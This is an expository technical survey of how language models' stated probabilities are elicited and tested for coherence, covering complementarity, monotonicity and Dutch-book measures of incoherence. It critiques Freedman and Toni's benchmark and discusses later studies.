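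Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to factual questions and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They scored whole answers instead of "yes" and "no", but their result is a good reason to keep the surrounding wording identical when comparing a claim with its negation. How the probability is obtained also matters, since Li and colleagues found that Qwen's token probabilities and the probabilities it stated in writing erred in opposite directions.

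A similar calculation can measure a model's confidence in its own answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a model answer a question and then judge that answer true or false. They divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the answer were "nobody knows", the result would be the model's probability that nobody knows.

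All these methods require access to token probabilities, which companies often restrict. When Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests, OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

### Averaging over numeric tokens

The third of Freedman and Toni's readouts combines a request for a number with token probabilities. The model receives the same prompt as before, but the evaluator looks at the five likeliest tokens for its reply, multiplies each number by its probability, and adds the results. In the example from the discussion of softmax, where the average was about 94%, the full calculation is:

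0.803 × 95 + 0.179 × 90 + 0.010 × 98 + 0.007 × 85 + 0.001 × 80 = 94.05

The average of many replies sampled from these token probabilities would approach the same 94.05. The calculation therefore removes the random error of averaging only five replies, but it keeps any bias in the numbers themselves, including a tendency to answer 95.

The five probabilities in the example sum to 1. If they summed to only 0.9, the formula's result would be too low. A model whose numbers for a claim and its negation averaged 70% and 30% would appear to give 63% and 27%, which sum to 90%. Dividing the result by the total probability of the five tokens corrects this. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a way of training models to state their confidence, avoids the problem by applying softmax only to the tokens for whole numbers from 0 to 100.

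Freedman and Toni could use this readout only with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The smaller open models didn't reliably follow the instruction to reply with a number, so some of their most likely tokens weren't numbers and couldn't be averaged.

### Counting answers that agree

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers instead of asking it for a probability. Matta and colleagues collected 16 replies to each question, used a language model to group those with the same meaning, and took each group's share of the replies as the confidence in that answer. If 12 of the 16 replies meant "yes", the confidence in "yes" would be 0.75.

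Sampling a model's answer repeatedly treats the frequency of an answer as the model's credence in it, which Matta and colleagues call the assumption of "sampling faithfulness". They point out that replies vary because tokens are chosen at random, whereas a credence concerns which answer is right. The frequency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, so an evaluator can change the supposed credence without giving the model any new evidence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the temperature that Matta and colleagues used, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of these numbers, so "yes" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

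Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced, also starts from repeated answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out a simple version:

1. Collect several replies to the same question.
2. Put two replies in the same cluster if a separate classifier judges that each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as the same answer.
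3. Calculate each cluster's share of the replies, *p*, and then the entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Five replies with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, and five with all different meanings have an entropy of 2.32 bits. Some versions weight each cluster of replies with the same meaning by token probabilities instead of counting replies.

Semantic entropy can't be the probability of a claim, because it has the same value whether the replies favour the claim or its negation. If seven of ten replies said that Mars once had life and three said that it didn't, the entropy would be 0.88 bits. It would also be 0.88 bits if the counts were reversed. An evaluator who wants a probability has to use the share of replies that assert the claim, which is 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

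Entropy over words instead of meanings is a poor measure of uncertainty. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found a correlation of about zero between a model's raw word entropy and the uncertainty that the evidence warranted.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to indeterminate claims

A model's replies can all agree even when the claim is quite uncertain. If it replies "nobody knows" every time, the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, however likely the claim may be. Matta and colleagues left out replies in which the model declined to answer, which is reasonable for factual questions. But if a model answered "yes" in 4 of 16 replies about Mars and declined to answer in the other 12, the confidence in "yes" would be 4/4, or 1.

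Forcing a model to choose one option doesn't reveal how it weighs the others if it always chooses the most likely one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of finding out where Llama-3.3-70B expected travellers from Indianapolis airport to fly. When the model had to name a single destination, 300 requests produced only two different airports. A single request for a whole distribution produced 35. The repeated choices showed which airport the model would pick, but gave almost no information about the probabilities of the others.

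A model can also repeat the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five replies agree on a wrong answer, so the entropy is 0. For this reason, *Position* (2026) argues that the usual methods for language models measure only the internal consistency of their outputs. An evaluator can check how often consistent answers to factual questions are wrong, but can't do this for claims that nobody can mark right or wrong.

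These methods are also hard to use in a test of coherence, because they score answers that the model has generated, whereas the test needs probabilities for claims that the evaluator supplies. The evaluator can turn a claim into a yes/no question, but the replies then have the problems described above. Freedman and Toni considered Kuhn's method but found it unclear how to adapt it to the probability of a claim.

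### Uncertainty methods under ambiguity

Questions with several right answers cause a similar problem. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The first is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. Only insulin is correct, so varied answers are a sign of ignorance. The second is which drug treats type 2 diabetes. Several do, so a well-informed model may name different ones on different occasions.

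Tomov and colleagues split a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(*p\**, *p*) = H(*p\**) + KL(*p\**‖*p*)

Here *p\** is the correct distribution over answers and *p* is the model's. The cross-entropy, on the left side, is the sum of the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy H(*p\**) is the uncertainty that even a perfect model would have, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the correct one.

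Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If the correct distribution is also 0.5 and 0.5, the unavoidable uncertainty is 1 bit and the model's error is 0. If the first answer is certainly right, the unavoidable uncertainty is 0 and the model's error is 1 bit. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the model is ignorant or exactly right. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

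They then tested how well semantic entropy and other methods ranked questions by the size of a model's error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with one right answer. On two sets of questions that could have several right answers, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on one set and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the other.

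The mathematical result applies to unsettled claims if we take *p\** to be the distribution that the evidence supports. The experiment is less directly relevant, because Tomov and colleagues estimated *p\** from how often each answer appeared in Wikipedia with the question's keywords. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all essential to a fire, but their shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 reflect how often people write about them. A model that always answered "heat" would be far from this distribution but not wrong about fire.

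*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) compared methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single answer, another had several, and the third lacked information needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" When a question has *N* equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of about 1/*N*, so methods based on token probabilities wrongly rate the model as uncertain. When the question lacked information, the models almost always assumed a meaning and answered confidently.

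No method was best throughout. In the tests that included questions with missing information, asking the model for its confidence worked best for Qwen-2.5 14B and second best for Gemma 3 12B. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate measure of ambiguity helped predict errors, but this method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not.

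An indeterminate claim, such as "Mars once had life", need not lack essential information or be one of several right answers to a question. But a model with no relevant gaps in its knowledge would still give varied or noncommittal answers when a claim is indeterminate, when essential information is missing, or when a question has several right answers, so variation is poor evidence of ignorance.

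### Argumentative language models

An argumentative language model derives its verdict from arguments for and against a claim. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, proposed the method partly because claims often have no straightforward truth value. It has three steps:

1. The model writes arguments that support the claim and arguments that attack it. It can then write arguments for and against each of these, which produces a tree with the claim at the top.
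2. The model gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which represents its strength before any counterarguments. The claim also needs a base score, which can come from the model or be fixed at 0.5.
3. A formula combines the scores, starting from the arguments at the ends of the branches.

The usual formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Let *b* be the base score of a claim or argument, *s* the combined strength of its supporters and *a* the combined strength of its attackers. Its final strength is:

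- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the support is at least as strong as the attack
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attack is stronger

A single supporter contributes its own strength. Several supporters with strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, so strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The same rule applies to attackers.

Freedman and Toni used one supporting and one attacking argument, each with a supporter and an attacker of its own. That makes six arguments and, with the claim, seven base scores. Here is an invented example:

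| | Base score | Support | Attack | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Attacking argument | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Claim | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

An argument for the claim is an argument against its negation, so if we reuse the same tree for the negation, the support and attack values swap. The support is then 0.6 and the attack is 0.8, so the negation gets 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the two results sum to 1. This works for any base score *b* if the negation's base score is 1 − *b*. If the support for the claim exceeds the attack by *g*, the claim gets *b* + (1 − *b*)*g* and the negation gets (1 − *b*) − (1 − *b*)*g*, which sum to 1.

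Freedman and Toni's test had no such guarantee, because the model produced new arguments and scores for each statement. If it had written an equally persuasive case for the negation, with the same scores as in the table, both statements would have received 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Reusing the tree would ensure complementarity, but only because of the formula, whatever the model's own credences were.

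It is also debatable whether the final strength is a probability. Repeating an argument increases its effect, since two copies of an argument with strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. Other formulas give different results for the same arguments. Quadratic energy, a formula in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), would give the claim in the table about 0.52 if the supporting and attacking arguments still had strengths of 0.8 and 0.6.

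The claim's final score also depends heavily on its base score. In an example from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works gets a final score of 0.75 from a support of 0.85 and an attack of 0.70. The formula gives 0.75 only if the base score is about 0.71. With a base score of 0.5, it would give 0.575.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of scoring the arguments: asking the model for a number, semantic entropy, and two other measures of similarity between repeated replies. Zhou and colleagues tested them on 36 combinations of models, datasets and settings, and judged them by how often the system correctly classified claims as true or false. Asking for a number was best in 25 combinations and not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. The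 models were fairly small, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

The sampling methods were at a disadvantage because their raw scores don't necessarily lie between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues converted the scores by ranking the arguments and dividing them into 20 groups, so a high score meant that an argument was more certain than most of the others, not that it was probably true. The sampling methods also couldn't produce base scores for the claims, because the claims came from the datasets and not from the model. Zhou and colleagues either fixed these base scores at 0.5 or asked the model for them. When they asked GPT-4o mini directly for the argument scores, asking it for the claims' base scores as well raised accuracy by 4.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Much of the system's success therefore depended on the simplest method, asking the model directly.

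A later system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) allows any number of arguments and can return "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". But it bases that verdict on the claim's final strength, so it can't distinguish a claim with balanced evidence from one with no truth value.

### Choosing a readout

For unsettled claims, asking the model for a number is the best starting point. This method targets the claim itself, works with any model, and did well in Goloburda's tests on ambiguous questions and Zhou's on arguments. Its answers can still be incoherent, since all four methods Freedman and Toni tried often gave numbers that broke the rules of probability. With any method, the evaluator should also offer "neither" as an option for claims that may have no truth value.

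| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Suitability for indeterminate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | The claim's probability, as the model states it | Text | Good, though models favour a few round numbers |
| Asking after step-by-step reasoning | The claim's probability, as the model states it | Text | Good, though the reasoning may differ between a claim and its negation |
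| "Yes" against "no" | The claim's probability, or the model's tendency to answer "yes" | Token probabilities | Fair, if the evaluator checks how much probability falls on other replies |
| Average of numeric tokens | The average of the probabilities the model might state | Token probabilities | Good, if the likeliest tokens are all numbers |
| Share of answers that agree | How often the model gives an answer | Many replies and a way to group them | Poor, because a model can repeat one answer to an uncertain question |
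| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning of the answers varies | Many replies and a classifier; token probabilities in some versions | Unsuitable, because it doesn't show which side the answers favour |
| Argumentative language model | The claim's strength after weighing arguments | Text, from several requests | Fair, though the result depends on the formula and the base scores |

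## Do models obey the rules on claims that the evidence leaves unsettled?

Freedman and Toni found that the models they tested often broke the rules on such claims. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the probabilities of a claim and its negation in separate prompts, the two numbers added up to less than 85% or more than 115% in 46% of cases, which is strong evidence of incoherence. Their results on monotonicity are harder to interpret, because they counted a model as failing when it gave two claims the same probability. All seven of their models came out by August 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

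### The Rational Probabilistic Belief dataset

Freedman and Toni asked GPT-4o to write claims with a 10% probability of being true, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They used a basic prompt and three variations, which told GPT-4o to pose as an expert, to write historical claims, or to write scientific claims. Each prompt produced 200 claims, for a total of 800.

Freedman and Toni deleted any claim whose text overlapped with another's by at least 90% and removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 517. Two claims with the same meaning but different wording could both remain, so the set provides somewhat less independent evidence than 517 claims with different meanings would. Freedman and Toni accepted such pairs because wording sometimes changes a model's estimate.

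GPT-4o then rewrote each claim as its negation, as a more specific claim and as a more general one, for a total of 2,068 statements. Freedman and Toni checked every rewritten claim and corrected the faulty ones. They wanted the new claims to be nearly as probable as the originals, so that the test would be hard. The claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people could validly be made more specific by adding that they are also more than twice as tall. But any reasonable model would give that version a probability near 0, so testing it would reveal very little.

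The main test used the 400 claims left after 117 were set aside for choosing a prompt. GPT-4o mini and five open models rated all 400, but GPT-4o rated only 100 because of the cost. The scoring compared each model's answers only with one another, not with the target percentages.

### Results by model and method

For monotonicity, the first number in each cell below is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original. The second is the percentage in which it gave the more general claim a higher probability. Probabilities chosen at random would score about 50 on each.

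| Model | Asked for a number | Told to think step by step | Argumentation | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 / 72.5 | 56.5 / 71.2 | 58.2 / 75.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 / 74.8 | 61.5 / 78.5 | 59.8 / 74.5 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.8 / 73.8 | 51.5 / 73.0 | 51.4 / 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 45.2 / 51.5 | 46.2 / 54.5 | 50.0 / 50.7 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8 / 78.8 | 59.8 / 77.5 | 55.0 / 77.0 | – |
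| GPT-4o mini | 62.7 / 77.1 | 61.0 / 76.7 | 69.2 / 83.5 | 71.2 / 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.0 / 74.0 | 66.0 / 79.0 | 62.0 / 82.0 | 76.0 / 83.0 |

Every model did worse with the more specific claims than with the more general ones, whichever method Freedman and Toni used. The paper doesn't explain why. The extra detail may have made some claims sound more plausible, or GPT-4o may have changed the claims less when it made them more specific.

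For complementarity, each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which the sum of the probabilities of a claim and its negation differed from 100% by more than 5, 10 and 15 points. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Asked for a number | Told to think step by step | Argumentation | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 / 94.2 / 90.5 | 96.0 / 93.2 / 89.2 | 85.8 / 72.0 / 61.5 | – |
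| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 / 76.5 / 67.5 | 90.8 / 82.2 / 74.0 | 84.0 / 73.5 / 65.2 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0 / 77.5 / 70.0 | 89.2 / 78.8 / 72.8 | 89.0 / 77.5 / 71.9 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 81.8 / 66.2 / 50.2 | 82.2 / 62.3 / 46.8 | 92.2 / 84.2 / 74.8 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.2 / 83.2 / 78.8 | 92.2 / 84.5 / 77.5 | 85.0 / 72.0 / 61.3 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.6 / 52.9 / 44.6 | 73.9 / 52.9 / 44.1 | 77.0 / 57.2 / 45.8 | 72.9 / 54.9 / 44.1 |
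| GPT-4o | 82.0 / 59.0 / 46.0 | 80.0 / 56.0 / 46.0 | 72.0 / 61.0 / 51.0 | 75.0 / 58.0 / 52.0 |

None of the methods solved the problem. Freedman and Toni write that step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, especially in smaller models, but their results barely support this. Among the five open models, the instruction to reason step by step raised both monotonicity scores for Llama 3.1 and Gemma and lowered both for the other three. It also made Llama 3.1 worse at complementarity. The prompt asked for only a score, so this was a weak test of reasoning.

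Argumentation had mixed effects. It raised both of GPT-4o mini's monotonicity scores by more than 6 points. The share of totals that were off by more than 15 points fell from 90.5% to 61.5% for Llama 3 but rose from 50.2% to 74.8% for Gemma.

Token averaging raised both monotonicity scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only two models that could use it. Freedman and Toni's text mistakenly reports an improvement only for GPT-4o, but in their tables GPT-4o mini's scores rose from 62.7% to 71.2% and from 77.1% to 82.5%. Complementarity hardly improved in either model.

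### Equal probabilities counted as failures

Probability theory allows a claim to be exactly as probable as one it implies. Freedman and Toni nevertheless required the more general claim in each pair to be strictly more probable, arguing that it always covers some extra possibility with a probability above 0. In their example, the extra possibility is that left-handed and right-handed people have the same average IQ. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, because the averages of two large groups are hardly ever exactly equal.

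Even if a model's credences in two claims always differ, a coherent model can fail the test by rounding. Suppose the credences differ by 2 percentage points and the model rounds each to the nearest 5. The rounded numbers will differ only if a rounding boundary lies between the two credences, which happens in about 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the model gives both claims the same probability and fails. Freedman and Toni chose claims with similar probabilities, which made small gaps likely.

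Models round heavily. In Dai and Wang's test, models answering on a scale from 0 to 100 used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Li and colleagues collected 960 written probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B and found eight different values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of the answers.

Freedman and Toni averaged five replies to each statement, which removes some ties but not all. In their example of token probabilities, the token 95 has a probability of about 80% and the token 90 about 18%. If the replies to two statements both had these probabilities, their five-reply averages would be equal in more than a quarter of cases.

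The improvement from token averaging also suggests that ties mattered. Token averaging produces weighted averages, which are seldom exactly equal for two statements. If it only broke ties at random, half of the tied pairs would become successes, so ties in about 20% of pairs would explain all of GPT-4o's rise from 66% to 76% on the more specific claims. Token averaging made little difference to complementarity, where ties have no special effect.

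The scores for monotonicity are therefore lower limits. GPT-4o obeyed the rule in at least 66% of the pairs with a more specific claim, so it gave the more specific claim a higher probability in at most 34%. Token averaging probably gives a figure closer to the real rate of violations, about 24% for the more specific claims and 17% for the more general ones. That would still be a substantial failure, although some of the violations may have been by a fraction of a point.

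### Could random variation explain the results?

A model's replies vary, so the probabilities it gives for a claim and its negation may not add up to 100%, just by chance. Freedman and Toni allowed for this by using thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, but they didn't measure how much the replies varied.

A rough calculation suggests that the 15-point threshold is more reliable than the 5-point one. Suppose a model has coherent credences, but its individual replies vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five replies then has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, and the sum of two such averages has a standard deviation of 4.5 × √2, or 6.3 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the sum will miss 100 by more than 5 points in 43% of cases, but by more than 15 in only 2%.

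Chance could therefore explain much of the results at the 5-point threshold, but not those at the 15-point threshold. For chance alone to put 46% of GPT-4o's totals more than 15 points off, its individual replies would need a standard deviation of about 32 points, which is larger than the 29 points for numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100.

Chance affects the results for argumentation more, because Freedman and Toni could run it only once for each statement. If the final scores varied by the same 10 points, even a coherent model would miss by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. This makes the comparison with the other methods unfair to argumentation.

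Li and colleagues did measure this variation, by repeating the questions, when they tested Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. They found that chance would produce an average miss of about 0.6 points in a coherent model, but Qwen3.8-27B's average miss was 29.3 points.

### A model can pass by answering 50%

A model could satisfy complementarity perfectly by giving every statement a probability of 50%, but its answers would be uninformative. Averages of random numbers would also satisfy it slightly better than GPT-4o did. If we drew five random numbers from 0 to 100 for each statement and averaged them, the totals for a claim and its negation would miss 100 by more than 5 points in 78% of cases, by more than 10 in 58% and by more than 15 in 41%. GPT-4o's figures were 82%, 59% and 46%. The random averages cluster around 50, so two of them tend to add up to about 100.

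This means that complementarity scores can't be used on their own to compare models, even though GPT-4o ranked claims better than chance. Gemma 7B had the lowest monotonicity scores of the seven models, yet its complementarity results were close to GPT-4o's when both were asked for a number. A model that gave almost everything a probability near 50% would produce this combination, and Freedman and Toni's prompt encouraged moderate answers. When the OpenAI models broke monotonicity, they did so by wider margins than Gemma, as we would expect if Gemma's answers were close together.

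Freedman and Toni also report only how far each total was from 100%, not whether it was above or below. Their results therefore don't distinguish a model that is too ready to agree with any statement it receives, giving 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation, from one that is too reluctant, giving 40% and 30%.

### The choice of models

The comparison between models has several weaknesses. GPT-4o's results come from 100 claims, so a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 9 points. GPT-4o mini did slightly better on most measures when asked for a number, but the differences between the two models are too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o also wrote the claims, and we don't know whether this helped or hurt the two OpenAI models.

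The open models were small, and Freedman and Toni compressed them by storing each number in a model in only 4 bits of memory. This process, called quantization, makes a model easier to run but less precise. According to *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit compression usually lowers a model's confidence slightly, but the drop was 13% for one model on one set of questions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Proskurina and colleagues, in which a form of 4-bit compression worsened calibration and had the largest effect where the original model was already uncertain.

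That is worrying for a test of uncertain claims. But these studies measured confidence on tasks with known answers, and Freedman and Toni didn't run uncompressed versions of their models, so we can't tell how much difference compression made. Compression can't explain the failures of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which they used through OpenAI's service.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni cite their earlier result as evidence that models can't report credences that satisfy the axioms, but they study how models choose between options and don't reuse the dataset. Other researchers have run similar tests with better controls.

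*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave 16 models 60 scenarios with uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone will pass an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. It repeated each question five to ten times and recorded whether the two probabilities added up to more or less than 100%. Average totals ranged from about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at 110%, and every model's average differed significantly from 100%. The errors disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, so the models were inconsistent only when they had to estimate a probability rather than repeat one.

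Cho and Koshiyama also tested monotonicity, using 50 pairs in which one claim added a condition to the other, and counted ties as correct. Five models gave the longer claim a higher probability in 0% to 10% of pairs. When Freedman and Toni asked for a number, the failure rates for the more specific claims were 34% to 55%. The treatment of ties may not explain the whole difference, because Cho and Koshiyama's models were newer and an added condition may be easier to recognise than a subtly more specific claim. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to quote Freedman and Toni's failure rates as rates of incoherence.

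A claim and its negation also differ in wording, so a model might give inconsistent answers because it is sensitive to phrasing. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, checked for this with three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. They described both outcomes without using "not" and paraphrased each description. The models played members of a group, and each prompt included the member's own previous estimate and those of its neighbours. When Imel and Qi switched from one outcome to the other, they replaced every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p* to keep the information the same.

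The models' probabilities for the two outcomes should add up to 1. They missed that total by two to ten times as much as paraphrasing changed their answers, and they still missed it when Imel and Qi sampled repeated answers. So sensitivity to phrasing explains only part of the failure, at least in small models. One of the three models, Qwen3-4B, also gave totals above 1 on 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations. All three were compressed to about 4 bits, as were Freedman and Toni's open models, so this experiment doesn't show how compression affects the results.

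### Will larger models solve the problem?

Freedman and Toni concluded that larger models did better, but that the models' failures were too serious to assume further scaling would eliminate them. They suggested leaving probabilistic inference to a separate symbolic program.

The data can't show how coherence changes with size. The OpenAI models were trained differently from the open ones and weren't compressed, and OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. The OpenAI models also didn't always score higher. When asked for a number, GPT-4o ranked the more general claim higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 78.8% for Gemma 2, which has only 9 billion parameters. On complementarity, GPT-4o was clearly better than four of the open models but not clearly better than Gemma 7B.

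The caution about scaling has held up better than the evidence for it. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence varied by a factor of about 100 across 15 models and that more accurate models tended to be more coherent, but even the most coherent, GPT-OSS-120B, gave probabilities that allowed a bettor some guaranteed profit. Cho and Koshiyama found that the larger models from OpenAI and Google had smaller errors than the smaller ones, but they found the reverse for Mistral's models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models satisfied certain logical constraints less often, although it tested next-token predictions and not stated probabilities.

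Some newer models may come close to obeying the simplest rule, complementarity. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied it almost perfectly. But GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110% in Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, so success on one set of questions need not carry over to another, even for closely related models.

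## How can incoherence be measured across many linked claims?

Complementarity and monotonicity each compare two claims, so a model can obey both rules throughout and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for tomorrow's weather:

- Rain with strong wind: 0.5
- Rain without strong wind: 0.5
- Rain: 0.8

Any two of these numbers could come from a single probability distribution, but all three could not. Rain must come either with strong wind or without it, so its probability should be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The numbers are from a proof in De Bona and Finger's *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2014). An evaluator could add a check for this pattern, but longer lists of claims allow further patterns, so a model might pass every check and still be incoherent in a way that nobody thought to test.

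### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti published a theorem in 1937 that covers all the patterns at once. Take any finite list of events and the probability that someone states for each. Then these two conditions are equivalent:

- No set of bets at the stated probabilities guarantees the person a loss.
- Some probability distribution gives every event on the list exactly its stated probability.

The list can have gaps, such as the missing probability for strong wind on a dry day in the example. The theorem requires only that the missing probabilities can be filled in so that the whole set is coherent. As Andrews points out, if no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Adding answers to new questions might still make the set incoherent.

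### The largest guaranteed profit

The theorem only establishes whether a model's probabilities are coherent. To measure how incoherent they are, Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. The calculation has four steps.

1. List the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. The weather example has three: rain with strong wind, rain without it, and no rain.
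2. Make a table with a row for each event and a column for each atom. Enter 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. This table is the incidence matrix, *M*.
3. Let the bettor choose a stake *b* for each event, at the model's probability *p*. The bet costs *b* × *p* and pays *b* if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event.
4. Find the stakes that make the bettor's worst result as good as possible, while their sizes add up to no more than 1. Without this limit, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling the bets.

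For the weather example, the incidence matrix and the model's probabilities are:

| Event | Rain, strong wind | Rain, no strong wind | No rain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with strong wind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rain without strong wind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

In symbols, the bettor's result in atom *j* is the sum over events *i* of *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), and the measure of incoherence is

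ℓ(*p*) = max over stakes with Σ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1 of the min over atoms *j* of Σ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The goal is to find the largest number *t* such that the result in every atom is at least *t*.

In the weather example, the bettor's best plan is to buy a third of a bet on rain and sell a third of a bet on each kind of rain. The bettor pays 0.8/3 and receives 1/3, which leaves 0.2/3, or about 0.067. If it rains, the bettor collects 1/3 on the rain bet and owes 1/3 on the kind that fell. If it stays dry, nobody owes anything, so the profit is about 0.067 either way. The credences of 0.7 and 0.6 about life on Mars give a larger profit, 0.15 per unit staked.

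### Profit and distance are the same number

The largest guaranteed profit also measures how far the model's answers are from coherence. To make the weather probabilities coherent while keeping the largest single change as small as possible, we split the 0.2 discrepancy equally and move each of the three numbers by 0.067, to 0.433, 0.433 and 0.867. Any other repair would change at least one number by more. With this method of repair, the largest change equals the largest guaranteed profit for every list of events.

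To see why, imagine that the bettor plays against an opponent who assigns a probability to each atom, and receives the average result under those probabilities. This can't hurt the bettor more than letting the opponent pick a single atom, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference which of them moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor can put the whole stake on the event where the model's probability differs most from the opponent's, and earns exactly that difference. The opponent's best choice is therefore the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible.

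De Bona and Finger proved a more general version that also covers conditional probabilities and ranges of probability, and they credit Robert Nau with similar earlier results. Computer scientists had been measuring inconsistency by distance and philosophers by betting losses, and apparently neither group had noticed that some of their measures were the same.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts for one stock. Let *z* be the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A bettor who buys a third of a bet on each part and sells a third of a bet on the whole makes 0.0334/3, or 0.0111, whatever the stock does.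 Equivalently, changing each probability by 0.0111 makes the three consistent, at 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. None of the model's answers to 11 other questions about the same day needed a larger change.

The measure depends only on the worst inconsistency. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a bettor can make a profit of 0.1 per unit staked. If the model makes the same mistake about a second, unrelated claim, the profit is still 0.1, because the bettor must split the same total stake across more bets. An evaluator who wants the mistakes to add up can limit each bet to one unit instead of limiting the total. The profit is then 0.2 for one mistake and 0.4 for two. De Bona and Finger show that this profit equals the smallest total change to the model's probabilities that would make them coherent.

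Long lists of events can also be hard to check. Each new event can double the number of atoms, so 30 unrelated events have over a billion. De Bona and Finger note that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every list, although specialised programs can handle many large ones. Andrews and Sarkar avoided the difficulty by choosing events with at most 256 atoms.

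### Incoherence in stock forecasts

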